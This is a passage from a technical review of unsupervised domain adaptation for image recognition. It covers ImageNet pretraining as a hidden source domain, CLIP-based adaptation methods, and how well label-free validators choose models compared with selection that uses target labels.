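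Adapted models are already close to this ceiling. French and colleagues' self-ensembling won the 2017 challenge with 92.8% on the YouTube images, compared with 93.4% for a similar network trained on YouTube labels. On the COCO images, the best version of COSMO scores 92.0%.

The remaining errors are concentrated in a few classes. That version of COSMO recognises 98.6% of planes but 71.2% of trucks. Trucks were also the worst class, at 65.4%, for an AlexNet that Peng, Usman and colleagues trained on labelled COCO images. Each class counts for a twelfth of the score, so raising trucks alone to 95% would add two points to COSMO's mean. The four recent methods that Li and colleagues compare using the same pretrained model score within 1.1 points of one another, so how each one separates cars from trucks could decide their order.

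### ImageNet as a second source domain

Nearly every network in this literature is pretrained on ImageNet, and Bousmalis and colleagues objected that this adds another source domain. The objection is especially strong for VisDA, where the task is meant to be recognising photographs after training only on labelled synthetic images. Every entrant in the challenge started from a network already trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

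VisDA's rules barred entrants from exploiting links between its classes and ImageNet's, but Peng, Usman and colleagues concluded that pretraining on ImageNet still made the problem "considerably easier". They urged researchers to work without it, because fields such as medical imaging have no labelled dataset of that size to pretrain on.

Source-only scores varied widely between entrants. On the YouTube images, the organisers' AlexNet scored 30.8% without adaptation, the winning team's network 45.3% and the runner-up's 64.3%. All three were trained on the same synthetic images.

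In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) tested the effect of pretraining data directly. They first built a common framework because they had found that source-only accuracy, which should not depend on the method, differed between the methods' published code. One method had a deeper classifier, another averaged predictions over ten crops of each test image, and a third augmented the source images more strongly. The framework gives all methods the same optimizer, starting weights and batch size.

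They also replaced the transductive evaluation usual on Office-Home with a held-out test, training on 90% of the images and scoring on the rest. This is stricter but noisier, because it leaves only about 390 test images per domain on average. At 75% accuracy, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about ±4.3 points.

For the pretraining experiment, they trained three ResNet-50s, each on a million labelled images from a different collection: ImageNet, Places (photographs of scenes) or iNaturalist (photographs of wildlife). They then used each model for three transfer tasks: photographs to clipart in DomainNet, photographs of birds to drawings of them, and scenes in the United States to scenes in Asia. To keep test images out of the pretraining, they removed from Places every image that appeared in the scene task, and from iNaturalist every class that appeared in the bird task. Each cell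 of the table gives source-only accuracy, then accuracy with MemSAC, one of the adaptation methods they tested.

| Pretraining data | Photographs to clipart | Birds to drawings | US to Asian scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.5% / 50.8% | 50.2% / 62.9% | 34.6% / 33.0% |
| Places | 35.1% / 41.9% | 40.8% / 54.2% | 42.0% / 40.2% |
| iNaturalist | 33.8% / 38.7% | 58.8% / 67.3% | 31.5% / 30.0% |

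On every task, the most similar pretraining data gave the best result. On clipart, an unadapted network pretrained on ImageNet did about as well (41.5%) as an adapted one pretrained on Places (41.9%), so choosing a suitable million images for pretraining helped about as much as adapting.

The labels in the pretraining data matter too. Kalluri and colleagues repeated the experiment with SwAV, which pretrains a network on images alone. Without ImageNet's labels, source-only accuracy fell from 41.5% to 36.5% on clipart and from 50.2% to 31.6% on bird drawings, as one would expect if ImageNet acts as a labelled source domain. Accuracy did not fall on the scenes, for which ImageNet's object labels are of little use.

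On the scenes in the last column, all twelve combinations of four adaptation methods and three pretraining sets scored below the source-only model. The researchers used the settings from the original papers, so retuning might help. But of the three shifts, a move to another region is the one a deployed system is most likely to meet, and methods that gain nine points on DomainNet lowered accuracy there.

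### Better backbones

Kalluri and colleagues also compared five backbones of similar size, all pretrained on the same ImageNet images. Swin, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches), lost the least accuracy between source and target. On the photograph-to-clipart task, it scored 55.5% without adaptation, compared with 54.5% for the best published result they cite for an adapted ResNet-50.

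They report how much the best adaptation method improved on each source-only model, as a percentage of that model's accuracy. The last two columns below convert these gains into percentage points and into the share of errors removed.

| Task | Backbone | Source-only | Relative gain | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs to clipart (DomainNet) | ResNet-50 | 44.9% | 20% | 9.0 | 16% |
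| Photographs to clipart (DomainNet) | Swin | 55.5% | 7% | 3.9 | 9% |
| Art to product (Office-Home) | ResNet-50 | 53.3% | 18% | 9.6 | 21% |
| Art to product (Office-Home) | Swin | 72.6% | 8% | 5.8 | 21% |

The researchers conclude that adaptation helps less with better backbones. On the DomainNet task, this is true by every measure. On the Office-Home task, the gain in percentage points is smaller with the better backbone, but adaptation removes about a fifth of the errors with either backbone, so it may be just as useful with the better one.

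The ranking of methods also changed. CDAN, an older relative of DANN, was the best method on the clipart task with three of the four newer backbones. PMTrans, a recent method designed for transformers, did worse than CDAN on this task when both used the same transformer. Earlier comparisons used a transformer for PMTrans and a ResNet-50 for the older methods, so at least part of PMTrans's lead came from the backbone. CDAN's result is more impressive because the published settings of the older methods were mostly chosen for ResNet-50.

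### How much target data the methods use

Unlabelled images are easy to collect, but Kalluri and colleagues found that adding more of them soon stopped improving adaptation. They gave each method between 1% and 100% of the target images, kept the class proportions constant and averaged over three random draws. On the clipart task, a quarter of the images, fewer than 40 per class, brought every method within about 1% of its accuracy with all of them. When adapting from paintings to photographs, accuracy levelled off at 10 to 15% of the images.

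Using all the source labels instead of half raised target accuracy by up to 10%, while doubling the unlabelled target data added less than 1%.

The researchers suggest that adversarial methods like DANN plateau because the classifier that tells the domains apart gains little from further images. Its accuracy also levels off at about a quarter of the data. They did not retune the methods for each amount of data, which may hide some benefit of the larger samples.

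They also see a conflict with the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, in which target error should fall as the unlabelled sample grows. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the number of unlabelled images appears in the full bound only in a correction for estimating the divergence from a finite sample. Once that correction is small, adding images can hardly reduce the bound, and the actual error need not fall even when the bound does.

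This means that a few dozen unlabelled images per class may be enough for a user. It also means that DomainNet's size mainly makes its scores more precise and does little to reward methods for using more target data.

### CLIP without a source domain

CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from a far larger collection than ImageNet, made up of web images and their captions. One part of the model turns an image into a vector and another part does the same for text, and training brought the vectors of matching images and captions close together. This allows it to classify images without any labelled examples:

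1. Write a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a stapler", and turn it into a vector.
2. Turn the image into a vector.
3. Choose the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector.

Researchers call this zero-shot classification. Li and colleagues compare it with source-free adaptation, where the learner still has the model trained on the source but no longer has the source data. The third column of the table gives the best of the source-free methods they list that do not use CLIP. COSMO, their own method, uses CLIP.

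| Suite | Source-only | Best without CLIP | Zero-shot CLIP | COSMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 78.5% | 90.2% | 79.4% | 92.7% |
| Office-Home | 59.3% | 73.5% | 79.1% | 86.4% |
| VisDA-2017 | 49.0% | 88.0% | 87.3% | 91.4% |
| DomainNet-126 | 54.7% | 68.1% | 80.2% | 85.1% |

On Office-Home and DomainNet-126, CLIP beats the adapted models without training on the source domain or adapting to the target. On VisDA, it is less than a point behind the best of them. It trails badly only on Office-31, where the adapted models have an advantage because the webcam and DSLR pictures show the same objects.

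Zero-shot accuracy depends only on the target domain, because the model isn't trained on the source. On Office-Home, CLIP scores 64.8% on clipart, 77.9% on art, 86.5% on products and 87.2% on real-world photographs. The twelve transfer tasks therefore reduce to four ordinary image-recognition tests, one for each target domain.

A gap of one point between zero-shot scores from different papers is not informative. Kim reports 78.4% on Office-Home for a version of CLIP that divides images into smaller patches. That version usually does better than the one in the table, which scored 79.1%. The two papers may have worded the class prompts or prepared the images differently.

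The full DomainNet, with six domains and 345 classes, is still hard. Kim measured a zero-shot accuracy of 55.4% on it, about 25 points below the figure for the cleaned subset. The subset omits doodles and infographics, the domains least like captioned web photographs, as well as almost two thirds of the classes.

### Adapting on top of CLIP

COSMO, one of the recent methods that use CLIP, starts with a ResNet trained on the source domain and combines the ResNet's predictions with CLIP's.

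1. For each target image, compute the class probabilities that the source model and CLIP assign, and merge them into a consensus.
2. Train a copy of the source model to agree with the consensus. At the same time, adjust the vectors for the words around the class name in CLIP's text, and leave the rest of CLIP unchanged.
3. Recompute the consensus as the two models improve. Keep it close to its first version for images on which it is confident, and let it move further for the others.
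4. At the end, discard CLIP and keep only the adapted ResNet.

With source probabilities $p_s$, CLIP probabilities $p_v$ and $K$ classes, the consensus for class $k$ is

$$q_k \propto p_{s,k}^{\,w_s}\; p_{v,k}^{\,w_v}, \qquad w_m \propto \log K - H(p_m), \qquad w_s + w_v = 1$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly over the classes, so the weights favour the more confident model. Suppose the source model gives "stapler" 60% and "hole punch" 40%, while CLIP gives them 10% and 90%. The source model gets a weight of 0.05 and CLIP 0.95, and the consensus is 89% for "hole punch". This works only if more confident predictions are more often correct. On Office-Home they mostly are. In disagreements between the two models, the source model is right more often when its entropy is lower relative to CLIP's.

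Li and colleagues also report the accuracy of the first consensus, before any adaptation, which helps separate the contribution of the source data from the effect of adaptation.

| Stage | Office-Home | VisDA-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| First consensus with the source model | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| After adaptation | 86.4% | 91.4% |

On Office-Home, the source model adds 2.5 points to CLIP's result, and adaptation adds another 4.8. On VisDA, the source model is trained on 152,397 labelled synthetic images, which were supposed to be the learner's only source of labels. Adding this model to CLIP at first lowers the result by almost three points, and adaptation on the photographs has to make up the loss.

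Before adaptation, the source model correctly classified some Office-Home images that CLIP got wrong. COSMO still classified 78.1% of these images correctly after adaptation, compared with 42.8% for a ResNet trained simply to copy CLIP.

Kim's method adapts CLIP without using a source domain. In a single pass over the target images, it moves CLIP's class vectors towards images it classifies confidently, keeps a running estimate of how common each class is and rescales the confidence. It raised accuracy from 78.4% to 81.0% on Office-Home and from 55.4% to 60.1% on the full DomainNet. Unlabelled target images thus help even with a strong pretrained model, but these gains are much smaller than the 20-point gap between CLIP and the source-only ResNet on Office-Home.

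The differences between recent methods are smaller still. On Office-Home, ProDe (2025) scores 84.5%, VSFOT (2026) 85.3% and COSMO 86.4% with the same version of CLIP. COSMO's average varied by only about 0.1 points between three runs, so its lead is probably real. But switching to the version of CLIP that uses smaller patches raises COSMO's score by 2 points to 88.4%, which is more than its 1.1-point lead over VSFOT. With the original version of CLIP and InstructBLIP, a model that writes a caption for each image, COSMO reaches 92.0%. CoMA, a 2025 method that also combines CLIP with InstructBLIP, scores 90.7%, well above COSMO with CLIP alone. If methods use different pretrained models, their ranking will therefore mostly reflect the differences between those models.

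### Has CLIP already seen the target?

The images in all three suites were on the public web, or came from collections that were, years before OpenAI released CLIP. This is a particular problem for DomainNet because most of its images came from searches for phrases like "aeroplane painting", so search engines already associated them with the right words. CLIP learned to make the same kind of association. Photographs from a robot's camera have no captions and haven't been selected this way.

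*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tests the simplest explanation for CLIP's scores, which is that its training data contains copies or near copies of the test images. It uses benchmarks that measure how well ImageNet classifiers work on changed images. The researchers removed every training image that was more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own images are, and trained new models on the rest. These models lost little accuracy and still generalized far better than ImageNet-trained models with the same accuracy on ImageNet.

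This is good evidence against near copies as the main explanation on those benchmarks, but the experiment did not cover Office-Home or DomainNet. It also does not rule out a weaker form of overlap. Removing the closest match to a test sketch of a dog can leave thousands of other sketches in the training data, including dogs in other poses, and a model trained on them still learns what sketches look like. A stricter experiment would remove all drawings and clipart and retrain the model on photographs alone. If accuracy on drawings then collapsed, CLIP's success on them would be due to training on images in that style.

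How much pretraining on clipart matters depends on what the score is for. Someone who needs to sort clipart has no reason to care whether the model has already been trained on it, and for them CLIP remedies the shift with less work than collecting a source domain and adapting from it. Exposure also doesn't explain all of the benefit of better models. Swin and ResNet-50 were pretrained on the same ImageNet images, and Swin still scored 10 points higher on clipart.

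The tasks in Office-Home and DomainNet-126 were hard because the learner had labels for one style of image and none for another. A model pretrained on captioned web images in both styles no longer faces that difficulty, so a high score is weak evidence of how it would handle a style missing from the web.

Results on less web-like images suggest that the distinction matters. Kim tested the same CLIP model on PACS, which has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of seven classes, and on Terra Incognita, which has pictures of ten classes from automatic wildlife cameras. Zero-shot accuracy was 89.1% on PACS and 46.0% on Terra Incognita, and adaptation raised the latter only to 50.3%. Camera-trap pictures are often dark, blurred or cut off, so some of the gap would exist for any model. But a user who had judged CLIP by its scores on art and clipart would have expected much higher accuracy on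 Terra Incognita.

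## Choosing settings without target labels

Every adaptation method described so far has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, the weight of the adaptation loss and when to stop training. Researchers on a benchmark can try many settings and keep the model with the highest target accuracy, which is called oracle selection. A user without target labels can train the same models but can't tell which is best, so they need a validator, a rule that scores trained models without those labels.

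Labelling a few target examples only to choose settings doesn't make much sense, because the same labels could train the model. For example, Bousmalis and colleagues could have trained on the 1,000 labelled digits they used for tuning.

### What 49 papers used

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers that seven leading conferences accepted between 2015 and 2021. Of the 35 with official code, 30 used accuracy on all the target labels to choose models. Two more used a subset of the target labels, and one used the labels to choose settings but not to decide when to stop training. Only two used no target labels, with one choosing models by source accuracy and the other by the confidence of their target predictions.

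The papers themselves were a poor guide to this. Eleven of the 35 named a validator, and the code matched the paper in just two cases, both of which used a subset of the target labels. Six papers claimed one of three label-free validators:

- Reverse validation labels the target with the adapted model, adapts a second model from this target back to the source, and checks the second model against the true source labels.
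- Importance-weighted validation measures error on held-out source examples and gives more weight to those that resemble target examples.
- Deep embedded validation (DEV) does the same with the features that the adapted network has learned.

None of the six repositories used the validator named in its paper. Five used oracle selection, and the sixth used the confidence of target predictions. The audit can't prove how each paper got its results, because a repository may differ from the code behind the published numbers. But untidy code is unlikely to explain all six mismatches.

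Some papers avoid the question by using the same settings for every task in a suite. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, which introduced DEV, suggests that researchers may find these settings on one task with target labels and then reuse them. Someone with only a single unlabelled target can't do this.

### The same tuning for every method

Musgrave and colleagues also re-ran methods from 20 papers on 19 transfer tasks: MNIST to MNIST-M, the six tasks of Office-31 and the twelve of Office-Home. For each method and task they tried 100 random settings, then searched again with the method attached to a different layer of the network. They trained the best setting four more times and averaged the five runs. They held out a fifth of each Office domain for scoring, whereas most papers score on the same target images they used for adaptation.

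This part of the experiment still used oracle selection, which chooses settings using target labels, so any change from the published results comes from the re-run and not from the loss of those labels. The table shows the gap on the task where it is largest. The reported figures are averages over papers from 2021.

| Gap in percentage points | Office-31, reported | Office-31, re-run | Office-Home, reported | Office-Home, re-run |
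|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method over DANN | 15.7 | 5.6 | 20.3 | 7.9 |
| Best method over source-only | 26.5 | 16.4 | 32.5 | 12.7 |

The reported 20.3 points are for the task from product pictures to art, where the best method in the re-run beat DANN by only 3.5 points. Musgrave and colleagues note that papers seldom re-implement their baselines, so a method from 2014 can keep scoring below newer ones without anyone having tuned it properly.

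Even the 5.6-point lead is uncertain, because it comes from Amazon to DSLR, where the test set has 100 images, and so amounts to about six images. It is also the largest of many gaps, so chance has probably enlarged it. On average over Office-31, DANN scored 86.7%, and the best method, which combined DANN with minimum class confusion (MCC), scored 88.7%. MCC penalizes target predictions that split probability between classes.

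The methods' ranking depended heavily on the suite. BNM, listed in the table, trains the model to make confident and varied predictions on target data. STAR trains randomly drawn classifiers to give different predictions for target images, while training the feature extractor to make those predictions match.

| Method | MNIST to MNIST-M | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 57.7% | 81.3% | 62.6% |
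| DANN | 93.8% | 86.7% | 65.7% |
| STAR | 95.0% | 79.1% | 56.2% |
| BNM | 63.0% | 87.1% | 68.6% |
| MCC | 63.1% | 87.9% | 69.8% |

A method's rank on digits barely predicts its rank on photographs. STAR is among the best methods on the digits and the worst on Office-Home, where it lowers accuracy below the source-only model's. MCC is the reverse. The networks may explain this better than the difficulty of the tasks does. The Office models started from ImageNet features, which already group objects fairly well, while the digit model was a small network that had been trained only on MNIST. Difficulty doesn't explain the reversal, since the source-only model has similar accuracy on MNIST-M and Office-Home.

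Adaptation also lowered accuracy in many cases. Seven of the 29 methods and combinations tested on Office-Home had lower average accuracy than the source-only model, even though the researchers had used target labels to choose the settings.

### What could make the re-run unfair

To keep the search manageable, Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same optimizer, weight decay, learning-rate schedule and batch size, and one learning rate for all parts of the network. They acknowledge that some methods may need other settings to perform their best. SymNet may be one of them, since it averaged 83.1% on Office-31 in their tests and 88.2% in those by Ringwald and Stiefelhagen, while the source-only models in the two studies differed by only 1.5 points.

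The training sets were also 20% smaller, which matters most on Office-31. Scoring on unseen images and averaging over classes had less effect. The usual scoring would have raised the successful methods' average from 85.7% to 86.7% on Office-31 and from 66.5% to 67.9% on Office-Home.

If the shared settings held back the newer methods more than they held back DANN, the re-run understates the newer methods' lead. This probably doesn't explain all of the drop from 20.3 points to 3.5, but the true lead may well be somewhere between the two.

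### Three ways to score a model

Musgrave and colleagues tested three label-free validators. Two of them look only at the model's target predictions, while DEV uses labelled source data.

**Information maximization.** Let $p_i$ be the class probabilities that the model gives to target image $i$, and let $H$ again be entropy, which is highest when probability is spread evenly. The score over $N$ images is

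$$\text{IM} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i)$$

The first term rewards using all the classes, and the second rewards confidence about each image. Suppose there are two images and two classes. A model that gives the first image (0.9, 0.1) and the second (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. A model that gives (0.9, 0.1) to both is equally confident, but it scores 0 because it predicts the same class for both.

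The first model would still score 0.37 if its two classes were swapped. The formula doesn't use labels, so a model that is confident and wrong can score as well as one that is confident and right. The score is also higher when predictions are split evenly between the classes, whatever the real proportions. Some methods train on this same quantity, so a high score may only mean that training succeeded in raising it.

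**DEV.** This validator estimates the target error from labelled source images. First, train a classifier $M$ on the model's features to give the probability that an image comes from the source. Each held-out source image $i$, with features $f_i$, then gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{n_s}{n_t}\cdot\frac{1-M(f_i)}{M(f_i)}$$

where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of source and target images used to train $M$. If these are equal and $M$ gives an image a 20% probability of being from the source, the image counts four times. With $\ell_i$ as the model's loss on image $i$, the estimated target risk over $n$ held-out images is

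$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\ell_i + \eta\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i - 1\right), \qquad \eta = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w\ell,\,w)}{\operatorname{Var}(w)}$$

and the model with the lowest $R$ wins. The second term reduces noise. Correct weights average 1 over the source distribution, so when the weights in a sample average more or less than that, the formula corrects the estimate in proportion.

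However, the correction divides by the variance of the weights. If a model's features make all the weights nearly equal, the variance is close to zero and $R$ can become enormous or undefined, so a useless model can be selected.

The estimate is also unbiased only if the same features imply the same label in both domains. An adapted network can break this condition even if the images satisfy it. For example, it might map target staplers onto the features of source hole punches, and vice versa. The domains then match, the model classifies every source image correctly and the estimated risk is low, yet the model gets every target stapler and hole punch wrong. Adversarial alignment tends to cause this same error.

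**Soft neighbourhood density.** Saito, Kim and colleagues, in *Tune it the Right Way*, start from the idea that a good model places target images of the same class close together. They compute the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ between the predicted class probabilities of every two target images. For each image, they turn its similarities to the others into a probability distribution and take the average entropy:

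$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(S_{ik}/\tau)}, \qquad \text{SND} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\neq i} P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$$

With the temperature $\tau$ at 0.05, distant images hardly count, so the entropy mostly reflects how many near-identical neighbours an image has. Higher entropy is better. For example, in a dataset with ten classes of ten images, if each class forms one tight group, every image has nine close neighbours and the entropy is $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. If a bad model splits each class into two groups of five, the entropy falls to $\log 4 \approx 1.4$.

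But if the model gives all 100 images the same prediction, every image has 99 close neighbours and the score is $\log 99 \approx 4.6$, the highest possible. Saito and colleagues point out this weakness and advise checking that the model has learned the source data well. They concede that a model trained to map all the target data to one point would be hard to detect with any measure.

### Choosing a model for Amazon to DSLR

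The transfer task from Amazon to DSLR shows how much accuracy depends on how the model is selected. Musgrave and colleagues saved 1.36 million scores throughout training on 11 of their 19 tasks, then checked which of all their trained models each validator would have chosen. They repeated this after discarding models whose source accuracy was below 98% of the source-only model's. They derived this threshold from the models with the best target accuracy, so it is not quite label-free. The accuracies below are on the target images used for adaptation.

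| Validator | Models scored | Chosen from all | Chosen after filtering | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information maximization | 61,000 | 80.4% | 75.1% | 94.7% |
| DEV | 48,000 | 3.2% | 73.3% | 95.6% |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 62,000 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 95.4% |

Chance accuracy with 31 classes is 3.2%. Choosing settings by information maximization with the filter gives accuracy 19.6 points lower than oracle selection, a difference more than three times the largest measured gap between DANN and the best method on Office-31. The selected model is no better than a model without adaptation, which scored 78.3% on the held-out images.

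Density selected a model at chance level on all 11 tasks, with or without the filter. The filter doesn't help because a network can classify the source well while giving every target image the same label. French and colleagues saw this when their network labeled nearly every SVHN image a 1.

The other tasks look similar. With the filter, the models chosen by information maximization average 68.7% over the 11 tasks and those chosen by DEV average 67.5%, while oracle selection averages over 82%. The source-only models average 71.5% on held-out images from the same tasks, so choosing an adapted model with either validator was, on average, worse than not adapting.

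### Why the inventors got better results

The papers that introduced these validators report much more favourable results, close to those of oracle selection. For CDAN, *Towards Accurate Model Selection* reports 92.8% from Amazon to DSLR with DEV and 93.1% with oracle selection. Saito and colleagues get 92.9% with density, against 93.3% for the best model. The DEV paper dates from 2019 but was posted to arXiv only in June 2026, so the unfavourable tests came after it and do not describe an outdated version.

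The main difference is probably the set of candidates. The inventors tuned one method at a time. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* combined five loss weights with at most five learning rates, and Saito and colleagues tried five loss weights and different stopping points for CDAN. Most of these models were reasonable. Musgrave and colleagues drew learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1 and pooled all the methods, which produced many broken models. A larger search can make the result worse, because a validator will select a broken model if it scores just one of them above the other 60,000 or so candidates.

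This makes the re-run a harsh test, and a careful user would search a narrower range. But a narrower range works only if it contains good settings, and people usually know that it does because someone has tuned the method on similar tasks using target labels.

Musgrave and colleagues also looked at each method separately, still with the filter. When DEV chose settings for MCC, the results averaged 3.3 points below oracle selection, with a standard deviation of 1.9 between tasks. Information maximization was only 1.2 points below for a method called BSP, but BSP was within about a point of the source-only model on both Office suites, so there was little to lose. For DANN, DEV averaged 5.5 points below the oracle with a standard deviation of 6.5, and a user can't know beforehand whether a new task will be one of the bad ones.

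Which method looks best can also depend on the validator. Saito and colleagues compared two methods that label the pixels of street photographs after training on scenes from a computer game. They scored each method by the overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Selection | AdaptSeg | ADVENT |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 40.4 | 43.6 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 39.5 | 40.2 |
| Confidence of target predictions | 39.3 | 35.6 |

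ADVENT leads by 3.2 points under oracle selection and by 0.7 under density-based selection, but trails by 3.7 under confidence-based selection. Its best score is higher, but it is harder to tune.

### Newer validators

Hu, Liang and colleagues, in *Mixed Samples as Probes for Unsupervised Model Selection in Domain Adaptation*, test a model on blends of target images. Their validator, MixVal, works as follows:

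1. Label every target image with the model's own prediction.
2. Blend pairs of images pixel by pixel, 55% of one and 45% of the other.
3. Check whether the model gives each blend the label of the image with the larger share. Score pairs with the same predicted class separately from pairs with different classes.
4. Rank all candidate models on both scores and choose the one with the best average rank.

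Pairs from the same class show whether the class forms a solid group, and pairs from different classes show whether the boundary between them is clear. (A model that gives every image the same label would pass the first check perfectly and leave no pairs for the second.)

Hu and colleagues compared MixVal with eight other validators on six adaptation methods. On Office-Home, the models chosen by MixVal averaged 69.8% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for reverse validation and 70.7% for the best possible choices. Density averaged 66.0%, slightly below the 66.3% from choosing by source accuracy. On VisDA, MixVal reached 77.9%, reverse validation 75.6% and the best possible choices 78.5%. But each search usually covered only seven values of one setting and used the final model from each run, which made the test even easier than those run by the earlier inventors. When Hu and colleagues varied two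 settings at once for a method called MDD, giving 28 candidates, MixVal scored slightly below reverse validation, information maximization and prediction confidence.

In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) compared 15 validators without proposing one of their own. They used 21 transfer tasks from MNIST-M, VisDA and the two Office suites, with ten random settings and 20 saved checkpoints for each of six methods. They split every target domain into three parts, for adapting, validating and testing. The table shows average test accuracy.

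| Selection | DANN | MCC | Mean of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft neighbourhood density | 46.5% | 35.1% | 34.5% |
| Information maximization | 62.8% | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Source accuracy | 62.4% | 69.1% | 65.6% |
| V-measure | 64.6% | 69.7% | 66.3% |
| Oracle | 68.3% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

V-measure, which had the best average rank, is an old measure of how well two groupings of the same items agree. To use it without target labels, one compares the classes a model predicts with the clusters its features form. Like information maximization, it cannot detect swapped class names, because renaming the classes does not change how well the groupings match.

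The source-only model scored 63.5%. With V-measure, MCC gets 69% of its oracle-selection gain over that baseline, whereas DANN gets only about 22%. Averaged over the six methods, adaptation gains 2.8 points with V-measure and 6.4 with oracle selection, so a published gain based on oracle selection would be more than twice what a user without target labels could expect.

These results also qualify Musgrave and colleagues' conclusion that differences between methods matter little compared with the accuracy lost through validators. MCC leads DANN by 4.1 points under oracle selection and by 5.1 with V-measure, so the choice of method still matters with a decent validator. Part of MCC's advantage is that it is easier to tune. Ericsson and colleagues found that 43% of MCC's checkpoints beat the source-only model, compared with 25% of DANN's.

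They also found that the best validators worked better on target images not used for adaptation. Most papers, and the re-run by Musgrave and colleagues, validate on the images used for adaptation.

Source accuracy did surprisingly well, less than a point behind V-measure, but it isn't reliable on every task. From SVHN to MNIST, *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* reports 77.6% accuracy for a model chosen by source error and 93.5% for the best model.

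### When the source data are gone

Ericsson and colleagues also tested source-free adaptation on Office-Home. V-measure again had the best average rank. Selecting by V-measure gave models averaging 61.3% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for the source model and 64.9% for oracle selection. Several other validators failed badly, and for one method, the picks from four of them had under 2% accuracy, even though the unadapted source model was among the candidates.

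In test-time adaptation, a model adapts to each batch of images just before classifying it. On CIFAR10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial noise, fog and similar damage, a method called TENT raised accuracy from 70.6% to about 84% with most validators. On Office-Home, neither of the two methods beat the source model's 57.0% with any validator, and even oracle selection reached only 60.2%. A user who had tried TENT only on CIFAR10-C would reasonably have expected it to improve accuracy on Office-Home too.

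### SKADA-Bench

Lalou and colleagues extended the question to data other than photographs. Their SKADA-Bench, finalized in 2025, covers 51 shifts in four simulated and eight real datasets. It tests 20 shallow methods, which work on fixed features, and seven deep ones. For each method, an inner loop chooses settings with a validator, and an outer loop measures accuracy on target examples that were not used for training or for choosing settings.

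The table gives the correlation between each validator's score and target accuracy.

| Validator | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Target labels | 0.98 |
| Reverse validation (called circular validation here) | 0.71 |
| Importance-weighted validation | 0.56 |
| MixVal | 0.34 |
| DEV, density, prediction confidence | 0.06 or less |

Reverse validation was also the best choice for ten of the 20 shallow methods, but a score close to 1 could correspond to any accuracy from 50% to 100%.

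The correlations pool all the datasets and methods, which probably makes the two leaders look better than they are. Both measure accuracy on source labels, so they tend to be high on easy datasets with few classes and low on hard ones. This raises the correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between two settings on the same dataset. Entropy-based scores, by contrast, depend on the number of classes, so they are not comparable between datasets. Within single tasks, Musgrave and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 for DEV, much higher than its pooled figure here.

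SKADA-Bench reports each method's results using the validator that gave it the highest average target accuracy on the real datasets. This is a mild form of oracle selection, so the results are slightly inflated, but the gains are still modest. On a set of Amazon reviews with four classes, none of the 20 shallow methods beat the source-only accuracy of 70%, and a model trained on target labels reached only 73%. The most reliable shallow methods were simple linear ones such as CORAL, which made small gains and rarely lowered accuracy much.

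A method can fail to help even on the shift it was designed for. Reweighting is the standard remedy for covariate shift, but on simulated data with that shift it scored between 85% and 89%, compared with 88% without adaptation. Lalou and colleagues suspect that their flexible classifier already fitted both domains, because reweighting helped when they used a linear classifier.

Four of their deep results include recordings of brain activity, a kind of data on which few people have tuned these methods:

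| Method | MNIST and USPS | Office-31 | Office-Home | Brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 85% | 77% | 58% | 54% |
| DANN | 90% | 79% | 59% | 41% |
| MCC | 93% | 83% | 66% | 53% |
| Target-only | 98% | 96% | 83% | 56% |

DANN gains one or two points on the photographs but loses 13 on the brain signals. MCC does well on all the images and neither gains nor loses much on the brain signals.

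### Which validators hold up

For photographs with the same classes in both domains, V-measure has the best independent support, although that support comes from one study with ten settings per method. Reverse validation did well in SKADA-Bench and in the tests by Hu and colleagues, but it requires a second round of adaptation for every candidate, so Lalou and colleagues did not run it on deep networks. On those networks, MixVal worked best for four of the seven methods, including DANN and MCC.

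DEV and density are hard to recommend unless the candidates are few and known to be sensible. Information maximization avoids the worst collapses but did slightly worse than source accuracy in the comparison by Ericsson and colleagues. These judgments assume that no classes are missing from the target, since several validators give higher scores to models that predict every class.

No validator matches oracle selection closely enough for users to rely on a published accuracy to predict accuracy on their own task. Labelling a hundred or so target images may take less effort than a large search, and it would at least reveal a model that performs at chance level.

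### When no target data are seen

In domain generalization, researchers train on several labelled domains and test on another that the learner has never seen. Choosing settings is simpler because they can use held-out examples from the training domains, as a real user would. Nothing in training pushes the target predictions towards a single class, so there is less danger of the collapses that density scores wrongly rate highly.

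DomainBed, a 2020 benchmark for domain generalization, gave many specialized methods the same tuning as plain training on all the source domains pooled together. Its main finding, as summarized in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), was that carefully tuned plain training matched or beat many of the specialized methods.

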